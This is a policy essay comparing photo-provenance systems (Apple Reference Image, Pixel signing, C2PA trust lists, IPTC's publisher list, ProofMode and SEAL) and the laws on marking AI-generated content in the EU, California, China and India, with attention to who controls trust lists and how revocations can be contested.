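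The Pixel also automatically signs ordinary photos taken with its built-in camera app. If a dam bursts, a passer-by who photographs it with that app will have a credential, while one with an iPhone will have a reference image only if Reference mode was already on. For news pictures taken by chance, this may matter more than the better protection of the iPhone's sensor.

Google has less control over the outcome than Apple does. C2PA decides whether Google's authority stays on the trust list, and Google has only one of the eleven votes in C2PA's decisions. Anyone can write a validator that checks a Pixel picture without asking Google. Google also accepts C2PA's weaknesses. A Pixel picture gets the same "trusted" verdict as one from a product with a lower assurance level, unless the validator displays the difference.

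### What outsiders can check

Apple lets experts inspect the cloud software that develops a negative and confirm that it doesn't alter the picture, according to a passage quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026). Apple had already opened a version of the cloud system to researchers and offered rewards for finding flaws, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). C2PA doesn't require this much openness from the companies it approves.

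| Part of the system | What outsiders can examine | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Phones that researchers buy and test | That Apple certifies only genuine sensors |
| Cloud development | The software that processes the negative | That Apple's controls over its servers work |
| Fraud model | Its effect on pictures they submit | How it works and how often it is wrong |
| Record of photos and sensors | Nothing, since Apple keeps it private | That it stays private and accurate |
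| Revocation | Whether a picture still passes | That Apple had a good reason |

One reader of the 2024 report objected that only an outside audit of Apple's servers would settle the matter, and predicted that it would never happen. Apple (2026) has since published a report on an outside examination of part of the system. It covers the controls over how Apple provisions Private Cloud Compute, from May 2025 to April 2026. This is useful evidence about Apple's server management, but the period ended more than four months before Reference Image launched. An audit of provisioning would also not show whether Apple revokes pictures fairly.

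The cloud software that turns raw pixels into a picture is therefore the most carefully inspected part of the system, which reassures viewers who worry that it might add or remove something. The parts that decide whether a picture keeps its status are much harder to inspect, so Apple's openness does little for a photographer who worries about an unfair revocation.

Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised two other doubts, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). One was that somebody could photograph a screen. If a forger displays an AI-generated flood on a good monitor and photographs it in Reference mode, the sensor will sign the picture. Apple's promise of "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor" would be true, but the viewer would still be wrong about the flood. The fraud model might catch some of these pictures. Capture apps have long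 looked for them, but as Gregory notes, Apple's technical account doesn't specify whether its model does. C2PA cameras have the same weakness, so it is more a reason not to overstate what Apple has achieved than a reason to prefer C2PA.

The developers also doubted the anonymity guarantee because it depends on Apple's cloud. The picture itself depends on it too. A photographer in a country that blocks Apple's servers can take a negative but cannot develop it until the phone reaches them. If Apple closed the service, the remaining negatives could not be developed and would stay in a form that may identify the phones that made them. A Pixel needs to connect occasionally to get new certificates, but its pictures don't have to pass through a Google server before anyone can check them.

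### One company, every power

Apple holds nearly all the powers that C2PA's system divides among manufacturers, certificate authorities, the coalition and platforms. It certifies the sensors, holds the key that signs the finished images, decides on revocation, and is in effect the only entry on its trust list. It also controls how its Photos app displays the result. Schneier's readers found it ironic that the system spares photographers from vouching for their pictures by having Apple vouch for all of them.

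The security argument supports leaving only some of this control with the device maker. A company that designs a sensor is best placed to build a key into it, and the factory is the natural place to record which sensors are genuine. But making sensors does not qualify a company to judge a disputed revocation. Apple could keep the sensor keys where they are and let an outside panel hear appeals, or give independent experts confidential access to the fraud model's error rates.

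Concentration also creates a technical risk, because every reference image depends on the key of Apple's signing service. Apple presumably guards this key extremely well, but a thief who stole it could invent photo IDs that belong to no sensor, and Apple would have no record from which to list and revoke them. Apple would have to stop accepting the key and find another way to vouch for the genuine pictures signed with it. If a forger extracts the key from a single sensor, the damage is easier to contain, because Apple can revoke all of that sensor's pictures together.

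A manufacturer answers for failures under its own name, but only up to a point. Apple sells these phones from $1,199, and a scandal over fake reference images would hurt it badly. That gives Apple a strong incentive to prevent forgeries but a weaker one to admit to them, since it is also the party best placed to discover them. Making the hardware does not guarantee competence either. Nikon withdrew its cameras' certificates in 2025 after a photographer got a camera to sign a false picture. A photographer who dislikes a maker's terms, such as Sony's prices and eligibility rules for its signing feature, may have to buy a different camera.

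A photographer whose credentials are wrongly revoked has even less leverage. Famous fakes tend to cause scandals, but a few honest people whose pictures lost their verified status might never cause one. Apple's concern for its reputation therefore protects viewers from forgery better than it protects photographers from mistaken revocation.

### Viewing the picture elsewhere

A reference image is most useful if people can check it wherever they see it. 9to5Mac reports that users can share the images with their signatures so that others can authenticate them later. In its 9 September launch announcement, Apple (2026) offered programming interfaces that let other companies' apps display reference images on iOS, iPadOS and macOS 27. It announced nothing equivalent for Windows, Android or the web. Eight days later, Gregory still described third-party viewers as something Apple had promised for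 the future. A picture desk that uses Macs could presumably build the check into its own software, but most of a newspaper's readers would have to trust the newspaper's report of the result.

PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* had warned before the launch that the iPhone's system might not work with anyone else's. A camera that uses the open C2PA standard can sign a picture itself and needs to send only a hash for a timestamp, so one MacRumors reader was mistaken in guessing that Apple had avoided the standard because a C2PA server must be able to see the picture. Apple was willing to use another company's technology for the opposite task, marking AI-generated content. It promised to support SynthID, Google's watermark for such content, on most edited images later in 2026.

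Apple could add a C2PA credential to each finished reference image, as one of Schneier's readers suggested. The sensor would still sign the raw pixels and the cloud would still develop them, but any C2PA validator could read the credential. Apple would have to accept the coalition's rules to earn the "trusted" verdict.

C2PA usually handles revocation by withdrawing a certificate. If all reference images shared one certificate, revoking a single fake would affect every other picture signed with it. Apple could avoid this by giving each image its own certificate, as Google does, and could still revoke pictures one at a time. A link to C2PA therefore looks feasible, and Apple's reluctance to share control is probably a bigger obstacle than the cryptography.

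Apple doesn't have complete control even now. It left Reference Image out of the Chinese launch "because of regulatory requirements", so photographers there could not use the system at all. In the European Union, people could develop and view reference images from the start but could not take them with the new phones.

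## The case for public authority over the trust lists and their use

Governments already decide where Apple may offer its system. The argument for giving them more power is that if courts, insurers and election offices come to rely on the word "trusted", whoever keeps the trust list influences which evidence people believe. Nobody can vote out C2PA's Steering Committee, and a photographer whose camera loses its approval has no right to a public hearing. A government agency that made the same decision would normally have to give reasons. A court could overturn the decision, and the legislature could change the rules behind it.

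Law can also reach companies that have no interest in a trust list. C2PA can remove a product that breaks its rules, but removal doesn't threaten a company that never applied. The coalition could not make Apple adopt its standard, and it cannot stop a platform from discarding credentials on upload. A platform that keeps and displays them pays for the engineering, while much of the benefit goes to photographers and publishers elsewhere. A law can impose that cost on all competing platforms at once.

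"Public authority" can mean quite different jobs, and some are much riskier than others.

| Role of the state | What it does | Who holds the signing keys | What a hostile government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring disclosure | Orders companies to add, keep or display provenance records | Companies | Force companies to label pictures in misleading ways |
| Supervising the trust list | Checks certificate authorities and decides which ones are listed | Companies | Remove an authority it dislikes |
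| Issuing certificates | Certifies signers itself, or certifies the authorities that do | The state holds the key at the top of the chain | Create a signer under any name |

India uses a version of the last arrangement for electronic signatures. Under its Information Technology Act of 2000, an official called the Controller of Certifying Authorities licenses the companies that issue certificates and certifies their keys with a national root key. If camera certificates worked this way, whoever controlled the root key could invent a certifying authority, issue a certificate in a newspaper's name and sign a forged picture of the flooded street. Every validator that listed the root would mark the picture as trusted. Some countries also issue personal signing certificates on identity cards, which creates a separate problem for anonymous sources.

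### How Europe supervises without holding the keys

The European Union has supervised certificate authorities for years without taking over their keys. Its eIDAS Regulation of 2014 lets a company that issues certificates or timestamps apply for "qualified" status. The company hires an accredited auditor and sends the report to its national supervisor, which reviews it and normally decides within three months. If the supervisor grants the status, the country adds the service to its trusted list, a machine-readable file that the state signs. The European Commission publishes a master list that points to the national ones. Software in Lisbon can therefore check a signature backed by an Estonian company without anyone in Portugal having vetted that company.

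A qualified company must pay for a new audit at least every two years. The supervisor can order extra audits and withdraw the company's qualified status. The lists record each service's history, so software can check whether the service was qualified on the day somebody signed. Private companies run most of these services and keep their own keys, while the state signs only the list.

Qualified status has legal consequences that a place on C2PA's list does not. If a qualified company's failure harms someone, the law presumes that the company was at fault unless the company proves otherwise. A qualified electronic seal is an organisation's equivalent of a signature, and a court must presume that a document with one is intact and comes from where the seal indicates. A newspaper could in principle seal its photographs this way and get that presumption in any EU court, though it would not extend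 to what the photographs show.

Supervision of this kind would reduce C2PA's reliance on what applicants say about themselves. An outside auditor would examine each certificate authority, and a public body would read the report. But the EU's lists cover services such as signatures, seals and timestamps, not cameras. A supervisor assessing a phone would need requirements for protecting its key and its sensor data. C2PA's own requirements are the obvious starting point, so the industry might still set the requirements even if someone else checked compliance.

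National supervision also has a weakness of its own. Let *L*₁, …, *L*₂₇ be the member states' lists. Software that accepts all of them uses the combined list

*L* = *L*₁ ∪ *L*₂ ∪ … ∪ *L*₂₇.

A certificate authority on one national list is recognised throughout the EU, so the protection viewers get is closer to the level set by the most lenient national supervisor than to the average. Companies apply in the country where they are established, which makes it harder but not impossible to seek out a lenient supervisor. Browser makers fought an EU rule requiring them to recognise website certificates from listed authorities, but the lists' use for signed documents has been far less controversial.

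### Europe's duty to mark AI content

Recent provenance laws have mostly kept to the first role in the table, requiring disclosure. According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers, the organisations that use those systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

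The marking duty exempts systems that only assist with editing and do not substantially change the material. If a picture editor uses an AI tool to lighten the sky over the flooded street, the exemption probably applies. If the tool generates a new sky, its provider must make sure the file has a mark. Article 50 requires nothing of a company whose camera simply records the scene. The article helps people recognise some false pictures but does not help a photographer prove that a picture is real.

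The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the Official Journal published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. That extension has now expired. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, an edition of a newsletter on AI law, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

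The Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it names no standard or trust list. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies more detail. Six independent experts drafted it in consultation with more than 187 participants. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, declared the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. According to the Commission, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

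AI companies that sign the code agree to add signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark to their output. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the code combines the two because the Commission found that no single technique yet meets the Act's standards. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the requirement for signed metadata, though the code does not name it.

If IPTC is right, the code has made C2PA's trust list more important without making it more accountable. An AI company that signs its images will want checking tools to recognise the signature, so it will seek a certificate from an authority on the list. The clause on signed metadata requires a signature and a timestamp but does not specify whose certificate must back them, and Article 50 gives no public body a say in who gets a certificate. Several companies that helped to write C2PA's rules can now meet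 a legal duty by following them.

Signatories must also offer the public a free way to detect their marks. For now, a fact-checker may have to submit the same picture to each company's tool. Under the code, the companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together. The duty to mark content therefore took effect before there was a convenient way to read the marks.

Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show compliance. The Commission says signatories can rely on the code's measures, while other companies must convince national authorities, which may judge the same method differently. But according to the July regulation's preamble, such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a court could presumably still find a signatory's marks inadequate. If the Commission decides that the code is inadequate, it may adopt binding common rules, which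 could name a technical standard and perhaps a trust list.

### Who can correct the regulator

The regulation's procedures give some support to the accountability argument. The EU's AI Office, which directly supervises some AI systems, must send a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it. The company can see much of the file, though not internal documents. The office must publish its decision, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. A fined company can therefore appeal to judges who had no part in the decision, whereas C2PA decides its members' appeals internally.

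These procedures protect the companies that the office regulates. A photographer whose picture a platform has wrongly labelled as AI-generated could complain to the platform or to an authority, but would not be a party to the case, so the right to contest a fine would not help the photographer.

Enforcement has also barely begun. Poland's AI office, which started work on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body to be fully set up in the EU, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach, shut down a system or impose a fine. Officials were still working on an EU-wide technical standard for marks when the December deadline arrived, according to the same report.

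The largest gap is that Article 50 does not bind platforms that strip credentials, although such stripping was one of the main reasons for turning to law. The code forbids AI companies that sign it from deliberately removing existing marks when they process a file, as far as this is technically feasible. It only encourages platforms to preserve the marks on what users upload, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, which expects difficult questions about liability when somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it online. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and a regulator might use that duty against a platform that discards provenance data.

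### Cameras and platforms in California

California goes further than the EU on both platforms and cameras. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. A second law, AB 853, signed in October 2025, postponed these duties from January to August 2026 and added new ones for platforms and device makers.

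From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in the content they distribute and let users inspect it. They must not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures where keeping them is technically feasible. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must have them embed a hidden disclosure of the maker's name, the device and the time by default, and let users choose whether to include it. Each violation of either law carries a $5,000 penalty, and under SB 942 each day counts as a separate violation.

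A ban on stripping credentials is hard to apply because a platform can invalidate a credential without removing it. Suppose the agency uploads its photograph of the flooded street to a social network, which shrinks the file to save bandwidth. Like the picture editor's crop, the resizing breaks the match between the image and its existing credential, even if the network leaves the whole record in place. To preserve a usable history, the network would have to add and sign a new credential, and that signature would count as trusted only if the network had a certificate from a listed authority.

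AB 853 covers data that follow "widely adopted specifications" from "an established standards-setting body". C2PA fits that description well, but the law doesn't name it. Platforms also have to tell users when provenance data "reliably" show that a camera or an AI system made a picture, so they need a way to decide which signers are reliable. Most will probably use C2PA's list. Like the EU, California has increased the list's influence without supervising it.

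The law may also affect Apple's choice to stay outside C2PA. An opt-in mode in Apple's own format looks unlikely on its own to satisfy a rule that requires disclosure by default and refers to widely adopted specifications. Apple could keep Reference Image and add a simpler record to ordinary photographs on phones it makes from 2028.

### Labels in China and India

China's government wrote the technical standard itself. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. AI services must put visible or audible labels on content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the service's name or code and a reference number for the content.

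Platforms in China must check files for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. They mark a file as AI-generated if it has the label, as possibly AI-generated if it has no label but the user declares that AI made it, and as suspected AI-generated content if there is no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI. A detector could mistakenly place a real photograph in the suspected category, and the photographer would have no signature that the platform had to accept as proof.

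China's labeling standard has no trust list. It leaves space in the metadata for providers to protect the label's integrity but does not require a signature comparable to C2PA's, so someone with a metadata editor may be able to add, change or remove a label. The measures forbid malicious tampering, which means China relies partly on punishment where C2PA relies on cryptography. This avoids a dispute over who holds the keys, but viewers have less reason to believe a label when they don't know who has handled the file.

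India amended its rules for online services in February 2026, and the changes took effect on the 20th. Services that offer tools for making realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results prominently. They must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier, where technically feasible. Platforms with at least five million registered Indian users must ask people whether an upload is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and label synthetic content. The government dropped a draft requirement that visual labels cover at least 10% of the image. The rules don't specify a provenance standard or create a trust list.

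The following table shows who has to act under each law and when, as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must act | Starting date | Named standard or trust list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers; organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marks from older systems | Neither |
| California SB 942 | Large AI providers | 2 August 2026 | Neither |
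| California AB 853 | Large platforms; makers of capture devices | 1 January 2027; 1 January 2028 | Neither, but refers to widely adopted specifications |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms, app stores | 1 September 2025 | National standard GB 45438-2025; no trust list |
| India's amended rules | AI tools and platforms | 20 February 2026 | Neither |

Only California's laws deal with ordinary photographs at the moment of capture. The other laws mainly help people identify AI content. They may make viewers more suspicious of synthetic pictures without giving a witness at the flood any new way to support a genuine one.

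### What the security agencies advised

Government security agencies had recommended Content Credentials before most of these duties applied. In guidance dated January 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the US National Security Agency and their Canadian and British counterparts urged organisations to preserve metadata from when they receive a file until they publish it. They encouraged organisations to take part in C2PA's work and to keep secure copies of original media. They also recommended watermarks and fingerprints, which can help recover a credential that a platform has removed.

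The agencies saw governments as users of the technology, and suggested credentials for crime scene photographs, satellite images, scientific pictures and national archives. They supported legislation on transparency because not everyone who makes or shares media will disclose where it came from, and because detection tools need continual updates to keep up with new generators. But they did not propose that governments take over C2PA's trust list or hold camera keys. For networks without an internet connection, they suggested that an organisation might obtain prominent publishers' certificates itself, in effect creating its own small trust list.

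The guidance also warned against treating a missing credential as evidence of fakery, since people may withhold provenance information to protect their privacy or may lack the equipment. The agencies said the public might come to suspect unsigned media anyway once credentials became common. When they issued the guidance, the technology was generally optional and C2PA had not yet opened its conformance program. The advice is therefore a poor guide to how the agencies would judge today's list or the laws that now depend on it.

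### When a government judges the evidence

In April 2023 India's central government gave itself the power to appoint a fact-check unit that could identify online statements about the government's own business as fake, false or misleading. A platform that kept such a statement online risked losing its protection from liability for users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

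Two High Court judges disagreed about the rule in January 2024. Gautam Patel voted against it, objecting that it made the government a judge in its own cause. In March the government formally appointed its unit, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later. A third High Court judge, A. S. Chandurkar, sided with the challengers in September, and the court struck down the rule. He found that it violated the constitutional guarantees of equality and free speech and that its key terms were vague.

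The same conflict of interest would arise with photographs. Suppose the street flooded because a government dam had failed. Officials would have a motive to call the agency's picture fake, and a unit like India's could have forced platforms to remove it or risk a lawsuit. A supervisor of certificate authorities could check whether the camera keeps its key in protected hardware and whether the authority checked the manufacturer's application, without judging the picture. The Indian case is therefore strong evidence against letting officials rule on content, but weaker evidence against letting them supervise security.

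Governments also publish misleading pictures themselves. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested after a protest at a Minnesota church. She appeared to be sobbing in it, but the Homeland Security secretary had already posted a version in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. When journalists asked about the change, a White House official replied publicly that "the memes will continue".

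A state that ran the trust list would presumably put its own offices on it. A signature would correctly identify the White House as the publisher of the altered picture, and a validator could report "trusted" despite the alteration. A camera credential on the original would have helped more, because viewers could have compared the two pictures. The incident shows why an official signature should not count as proof that a picture is unaltered, though it does not show that every public supervisor would tolerate such behaviour.

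A disclosure law can at least bind the state as well as companies. IPTC notes that the AI Act's definition of a deployer includes public authorities. If a European ministry used AI to make a prisoner appear to cry and published the result as a realistic photograph, it would normally have to disclose the change. C2PA could hardly require this of a ministry that chose not to use its standard. The Act would not cover the same alteration made by hand in an ordinary editing program.

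Independent news organisations can also refuse an official picture. In March 2024 the Associated Press, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty Images withdrew a photograph of the Princess of Wales and her children that Kensington Palace had released, because they found signs of editing. The princess apologised for the edits the next day. No regulator had to rule on the picture, and the agencies could act because they did not need the palace's permission to call it unreliable.

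### Disclosure duties are different from state-held keys

Supporters of regulation can accept these examples and still defend a public role. A law that requires platforms to keep credentials does not let officials sign anything. To abuse it, a government has to issue an order, which a company can challenge and a newspaper can report. If the government holds a root key, however, it can create a false signer in secret, and readers may learn of it only after the forged picture has spread. The evidence for disclosure duties therefore does not support state-issued certificates.

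Judicial review works only if courts are fast and independent. The Bombay High Court took about 17 months to strike down the fact-check rule, while a news photograph can lose most of its value in a day. The Supreme Court's suspension mattered because it stopped the fact-check unit almost immediately. India's February 2026 amendments, which introduced the labelling duties, also cut the time platforms have to obey some government removal orders from 36 hours to three. Few companies could get a hearing in that time, and many would remove the picture first. A labelling law can be reasonable by itself but more dangerous when the same rules give platforms so little time to contest removal orders.

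A harder problem is that voters can correct only their own government. Platforms and phone makers often use the same technical system in many countries, so California's rules may shape what a reader in Kenya sees. That reader has no more influence over California's legislature than over C2PA's committee. Separate national trust lists would give more governments a say, but the photograph of the flooded street could then appear as trusted in one country and untrusted in another.

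The European model is a partial answer, because it places public supervision above private key holders and lets countries recognise one another's decisions. To use it for photographs, lawmakers would have to require outside audits and a right of appeal for the companies on the list, and limit supervisors to questions of security. They could leave the signing keys in the cameras. As of December 2026, EU and California laws regulate the companies that attach and display credentials but leave C2PA to choose which authorities to trust. From 1 January, California will require large platforms to show users provenance data, though no public body will have reviewed the list that most of them are likely to use.

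## The case for outside oversight and for several competing trust lists

An outside check on C2PA doesn't have to come from a government. Groups that document abuses by officials have good reason not to want those officials in charge of a trust list. In *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, written for WITNESS, Castellanos and Santos (2026) write that neither governments nor companies should ever get the power to define what is real. WITNESS wants to keep the shared list and add an independent body that can challenge how C2PA's members and other companies use the standard. Other groups and developers have built separate lists, or signatures that need no list, so that a photographer rejected by one key holder can go elsewhere.

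### Products that pass the tests and still do harm

A product can meet every requirement of C2PA's conformance program and still hurt people. Suppose a government orders a phone maker to put the owner's national identity number in every credential, with no way to switch it off. If the phone protects its key well and writes its records correctly, it will probably pass. *Trustworthy by Design* announces a WITNESS report that works through seven scenarios of misuse, including surveillance and profiling.

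*Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) proposes an independent body to review products that comply with the standard but break the law, defeat the standard's purpose or violate human rights principles. The body could recommend penalties, up to revoking certificates. WITNESS began arguing for such a body when C2PA approved the conformance program, and in June 2025 the idea was "still under conceptual development". The proposal rests on four principles, each of which leaves an important question open.

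| Principle | What WITNESS asks for | What the 2025 paper leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful impact | Findings that feed into the conformance program and can trigger action | Whether C2PA may reject a finding |
| Independence | Separation from product makers, certificate authorities and C2PA | Who appoints the members and who pays them |
| Global representation | Members from different regions and with different experiences | How to choose among groups that want a seat |
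| Transparency and accountability | A public charter, open processes and a right of appeal | Who hears the appeal |

The first gap matters most. The body could only make recommendations, yet WITNESS also wants the body's findings to have consequences. If each recommendation needed a vote of C2PA's Steering Committee, any three of the eleven companies could block it. C2PA could instead agree to carry out a recommendation unless it published its reasons for refusing within, say, 30 days. The body would then have some influence without being able to revoke anything itself.

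The other difficulty is money. WITNESS thinks C2PA should contribute resources, information and room to work, but stay out of the decisions. For comparison, Meta put $130 million into a trust in 2019 to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. C2PA collects about $570,000 a year in fees, and even a small permanent staff would use up much of that. If the eleven steering companies paid a special levy instead, they would be paying their own overseer.

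There was no public sign of the body by December 2026. In July, WITNESS and the Forum on Information and Democracy, which works on online information policy, held a meeting in Geneva at which Jacobo Castellanos called governance innovation possibly "the most impactful lever we have". But *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), WITNESS's report of the meeting, concedes that the mechanisms this would take "do not fully exist yet", a remark about governance in general that does not name this proposal. In November, Castellanos and Santos were still asking for "meaningful and inclusive participation" in running the infrastructure. WITNESS planned to start by studying the gaps in existing human rights law.

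### The harms assessment inside C2PA

WITNESS's case for an outside body draws on what it managed to do as a member. It joined C2PA in 2021 and helped write the coalition's guiding principles, which require a review of the specifications for possible abuse. This helped it in technical arguments, because it could point to a commitment the companies had already made. It also pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it co-chairs. The task force looks for security holes and, under WITNESS's lead, assesses how people could misuse the standard and whom it could hurt even when it works as intended.

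The method combines a harms framework from Microsoft with a human rights assessment from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. According to C2PA, the task force began with the technology's purposes, its users, and the non-users it would affect. It then listed ways these people could come to harm and looked for evidence from similar technologies. Finally, it proposed actions against each harm, such as changing the specification, writing guidance or working with organisations outside C2PA.

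Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory count 38 potential harms in four groups: denial of important services, infringement of human rights, erosion of social and democratic structures, and physical harm or psychological distress. Each harm is rated for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate effect on vulnerable groups. In the June 2024 version, C2PA (2024) gave the highest rating on all five to a "two tier trust system", in which audiences doubt small outlets that cannot afford to sign their work. It gave the same ratings to the risk that someone hurt by a misleading result would be unable to contest it. C2PA also thought it highly likely that niche tools would struggle to join its trust list. It rated energy use by blockchain-based systems low on all five measures.

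These ratings are informed guesses that the task force made internally, with help from experts in C2PA and from WITNESS's earlier research. The task force also sought outside views before the first version of the standard came out, in sessions that Gregory said in December 2021 included people from civic media, activism and digital rights. WITNESS later held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. A company could fairly dispute any single rating, but it would have trouble claiming it had not been warned.

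In its 2025 paper, WITNESS calls the influence of such assessments on technical decisions uncertain and says it was too early to tell whether C2PA's members would put the recommendations ahead of commercial pressure. Much of the advice went into guidance documents, which companies are free to ignore. WITNESS worries that a company could cite these documents, without following them, as proof that it had dealt with human rights. One entry in C2PA's list of remedies, *Due Diligence Actions*, notes that the specifications "do not preclude" use on older devices, but this doesn't oblige any company to support those devices.

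The history of the trust list also suggests that the assessment had limited influence. Until version 2.0 of the specification, a product could sign on behalf of a person or an organisation without a place on any list. C2PA acknowledges in its harms document that ending this practice may create barriers for small organisations that want to sign their own work. It kept the listing requirement and promised to cooperate with others on a wider range of tools.

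In comments on the EU's draft code for marking AI content, WITNESS (2026) described the result as a "gated ecosystem". C2PA (2025) says any organisation can join the list if it runs a certificate authority and follows the published policy. That addresses the objection for a company that sells certificates, but a community radio station does not want to run a certificate authority and would have to use an approved product or take its own software through the program.

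Critics have at least been able to use the assessment. The World Privacy Forum cites it as C2PA's own recognition that the technology could help suppress speech. The coalition cannot dismiss that warning as easily as it could if it came only from an opponent.

### An overseer would be worth capturing

If a body could get certificates revoked, the people it was meant to restrain would try to use it for their own ends. Suppose protesters use a camera app that a government dislikes. The government could lobby the body's members, nominate friendly ones, or file a complaint. A complaint looks easiest, because WITNESS's proposal covers "unlawful" products without specifying whose law counts, and an app that hides its users' identity may well be illegal in some countries. A company could also file complaints to hinder a competitor.

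The four principles provide a partial reply. A single government would struggle to control members from many regions, and a public charter with a right of appeal would help outsiders spot bad decisions. Anyone who captured the body would still need C2PA to act on its recommendations. But C2PA could also refuse to act when the body was right, so this safeguard protects harmful products as much as good ones.

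The body would probably also find it easier to act against small developers than large ones. Revoking a volunteer app's certificates might affect a few thousand people, while revoking those of Google's Pixel phones would remove the trusted label from new photographs taken by millions. Members would hesitate to recommend that, even if Google's breach were worse.

A narrower job would be safer. The body could review removals that C2PA has already decided on, suspend them while it heard from the people affected, and publish findings about harmful products, but it could not start a revocation. A government that captured the body could use it to keep a bad signer on the list for a while, but not to remove a good one. However, the body could do little about the phone with the compulsory identity number except publicise it. WITNESS itself allows that formal oversight may be unnecessary or even counterproductive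 in some settings.

### A second list, for newsrooms

If there were several trust lists, being refused a place on one would matter less. The most developed alternative to relying on C2PA alone is IPTC's Verified News Publishers List, which grew out of Project Origin. The list started in September 2024 with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR. IPTC says that it checks the publisher's identity and a certificate authority issues the certificate. The newsroom then signs its pictures in its own name, which many outlets consider essential.

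Truepic was the only authority at first. IPTC later added GlobalSign and now accepts any organisational certificate that complies with C2PA's rules. IPTC has also added Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ to the original three publishers, so the list now has at least eight. More are joining. They are a respectable group but a tiny share of the world's news publishers, and most are large European organisations.

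IPTC's *Verified News Publisher List application form* sets a modest entry test. An organisation certifies that it produces news, and that news makes up at least 5% of its weekly output in one medium. IPTC makes no judgement on editorial position, so a partisan outlet or a state broadcaster could presumably qualify. The listing would show who published a picture, and readers would decide what they think of the publisher.

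One certificate authority on C2PA's list can admit thousands of signers, whereas IPTC lists each publisher's own certificate. If *c*(*m*) is the certificate that signed credential *m*, and *P* is the set of certificates on IPTC's list, then

Publisher(*m*, *P*) holds if Valid(*m*) holds and *c*(*m*) is in *P*.

IPTC adds each certificate to its list separately, so a forger who gets a certificate from an authority doesn't automatically get onto the list. But this means IPTC has to deal with every newsroom, which is manageable for eight publishers and would be much harder for eight thousand.

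IPTC has also limited its own power to remove certificates from its list, and does so only in exceptional circumstances, such as when it added one by mistake. Expired certificates stay on the list so that checking tools can still recognise older pictures. This gives a newsroom more security than the makers of early C2PA products had when the coalition retired its interim list. But the authority that issued a certificate can still revoke it under its own rules, and IPTC warns validators not to trust a revoked certificate just because it remains on the list. One advantage of IPTC accepting several authorities is that a newsroom whose certificate is revoked could look for another.

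None of this helps the passer-by who photographs the flooded street, who isn't a news publisher and cannot join.

### Signing without a list keeper's permission

ProofMode is closer to what the passer-by needs. It is a free, open-source phone app that the Guardian Project developed with WITNESS, and it grew out of the same work as InformaCam. Gregory recalls that this work began about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. The two groups wanted every camera to have such a mode and talked to large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but they were too early.

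Like InformaCam, ProofMode records details of the phone's surroundings with each picture and signs everything with a key that it generates on the phone. No company or coalition has to approve the key. The photographer can send the picture, the record, the signature and the public key together. A human rights group that has already met the photographer and saved the public key can confirm that a new picture comes from the same phone, but a stranger learns only that someone signed it with a key.

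ProofMode therefore replaces one big list with many small ones, each kept by people who know their contributors. This suits a group with thirty trained observers, but not a newspaper that receives a picture from someone it doesn't know. ProofMode can also write Content Credentials, which would help strangers check its pictures, but then C2PA's list would matter again.

Neal Krawetz runs the image analysis site FotoForensics and co-wrote, with Golaszewski and others, a study criticising C2PA's security. He wanted to do without certificate authorities, so his Secure Evidence Attribution Label (SEAL) ties a signature to an internet domain instead. An agency that owns a domain generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites. Email services already use the directory in a similar way to check which domain sent a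 message.

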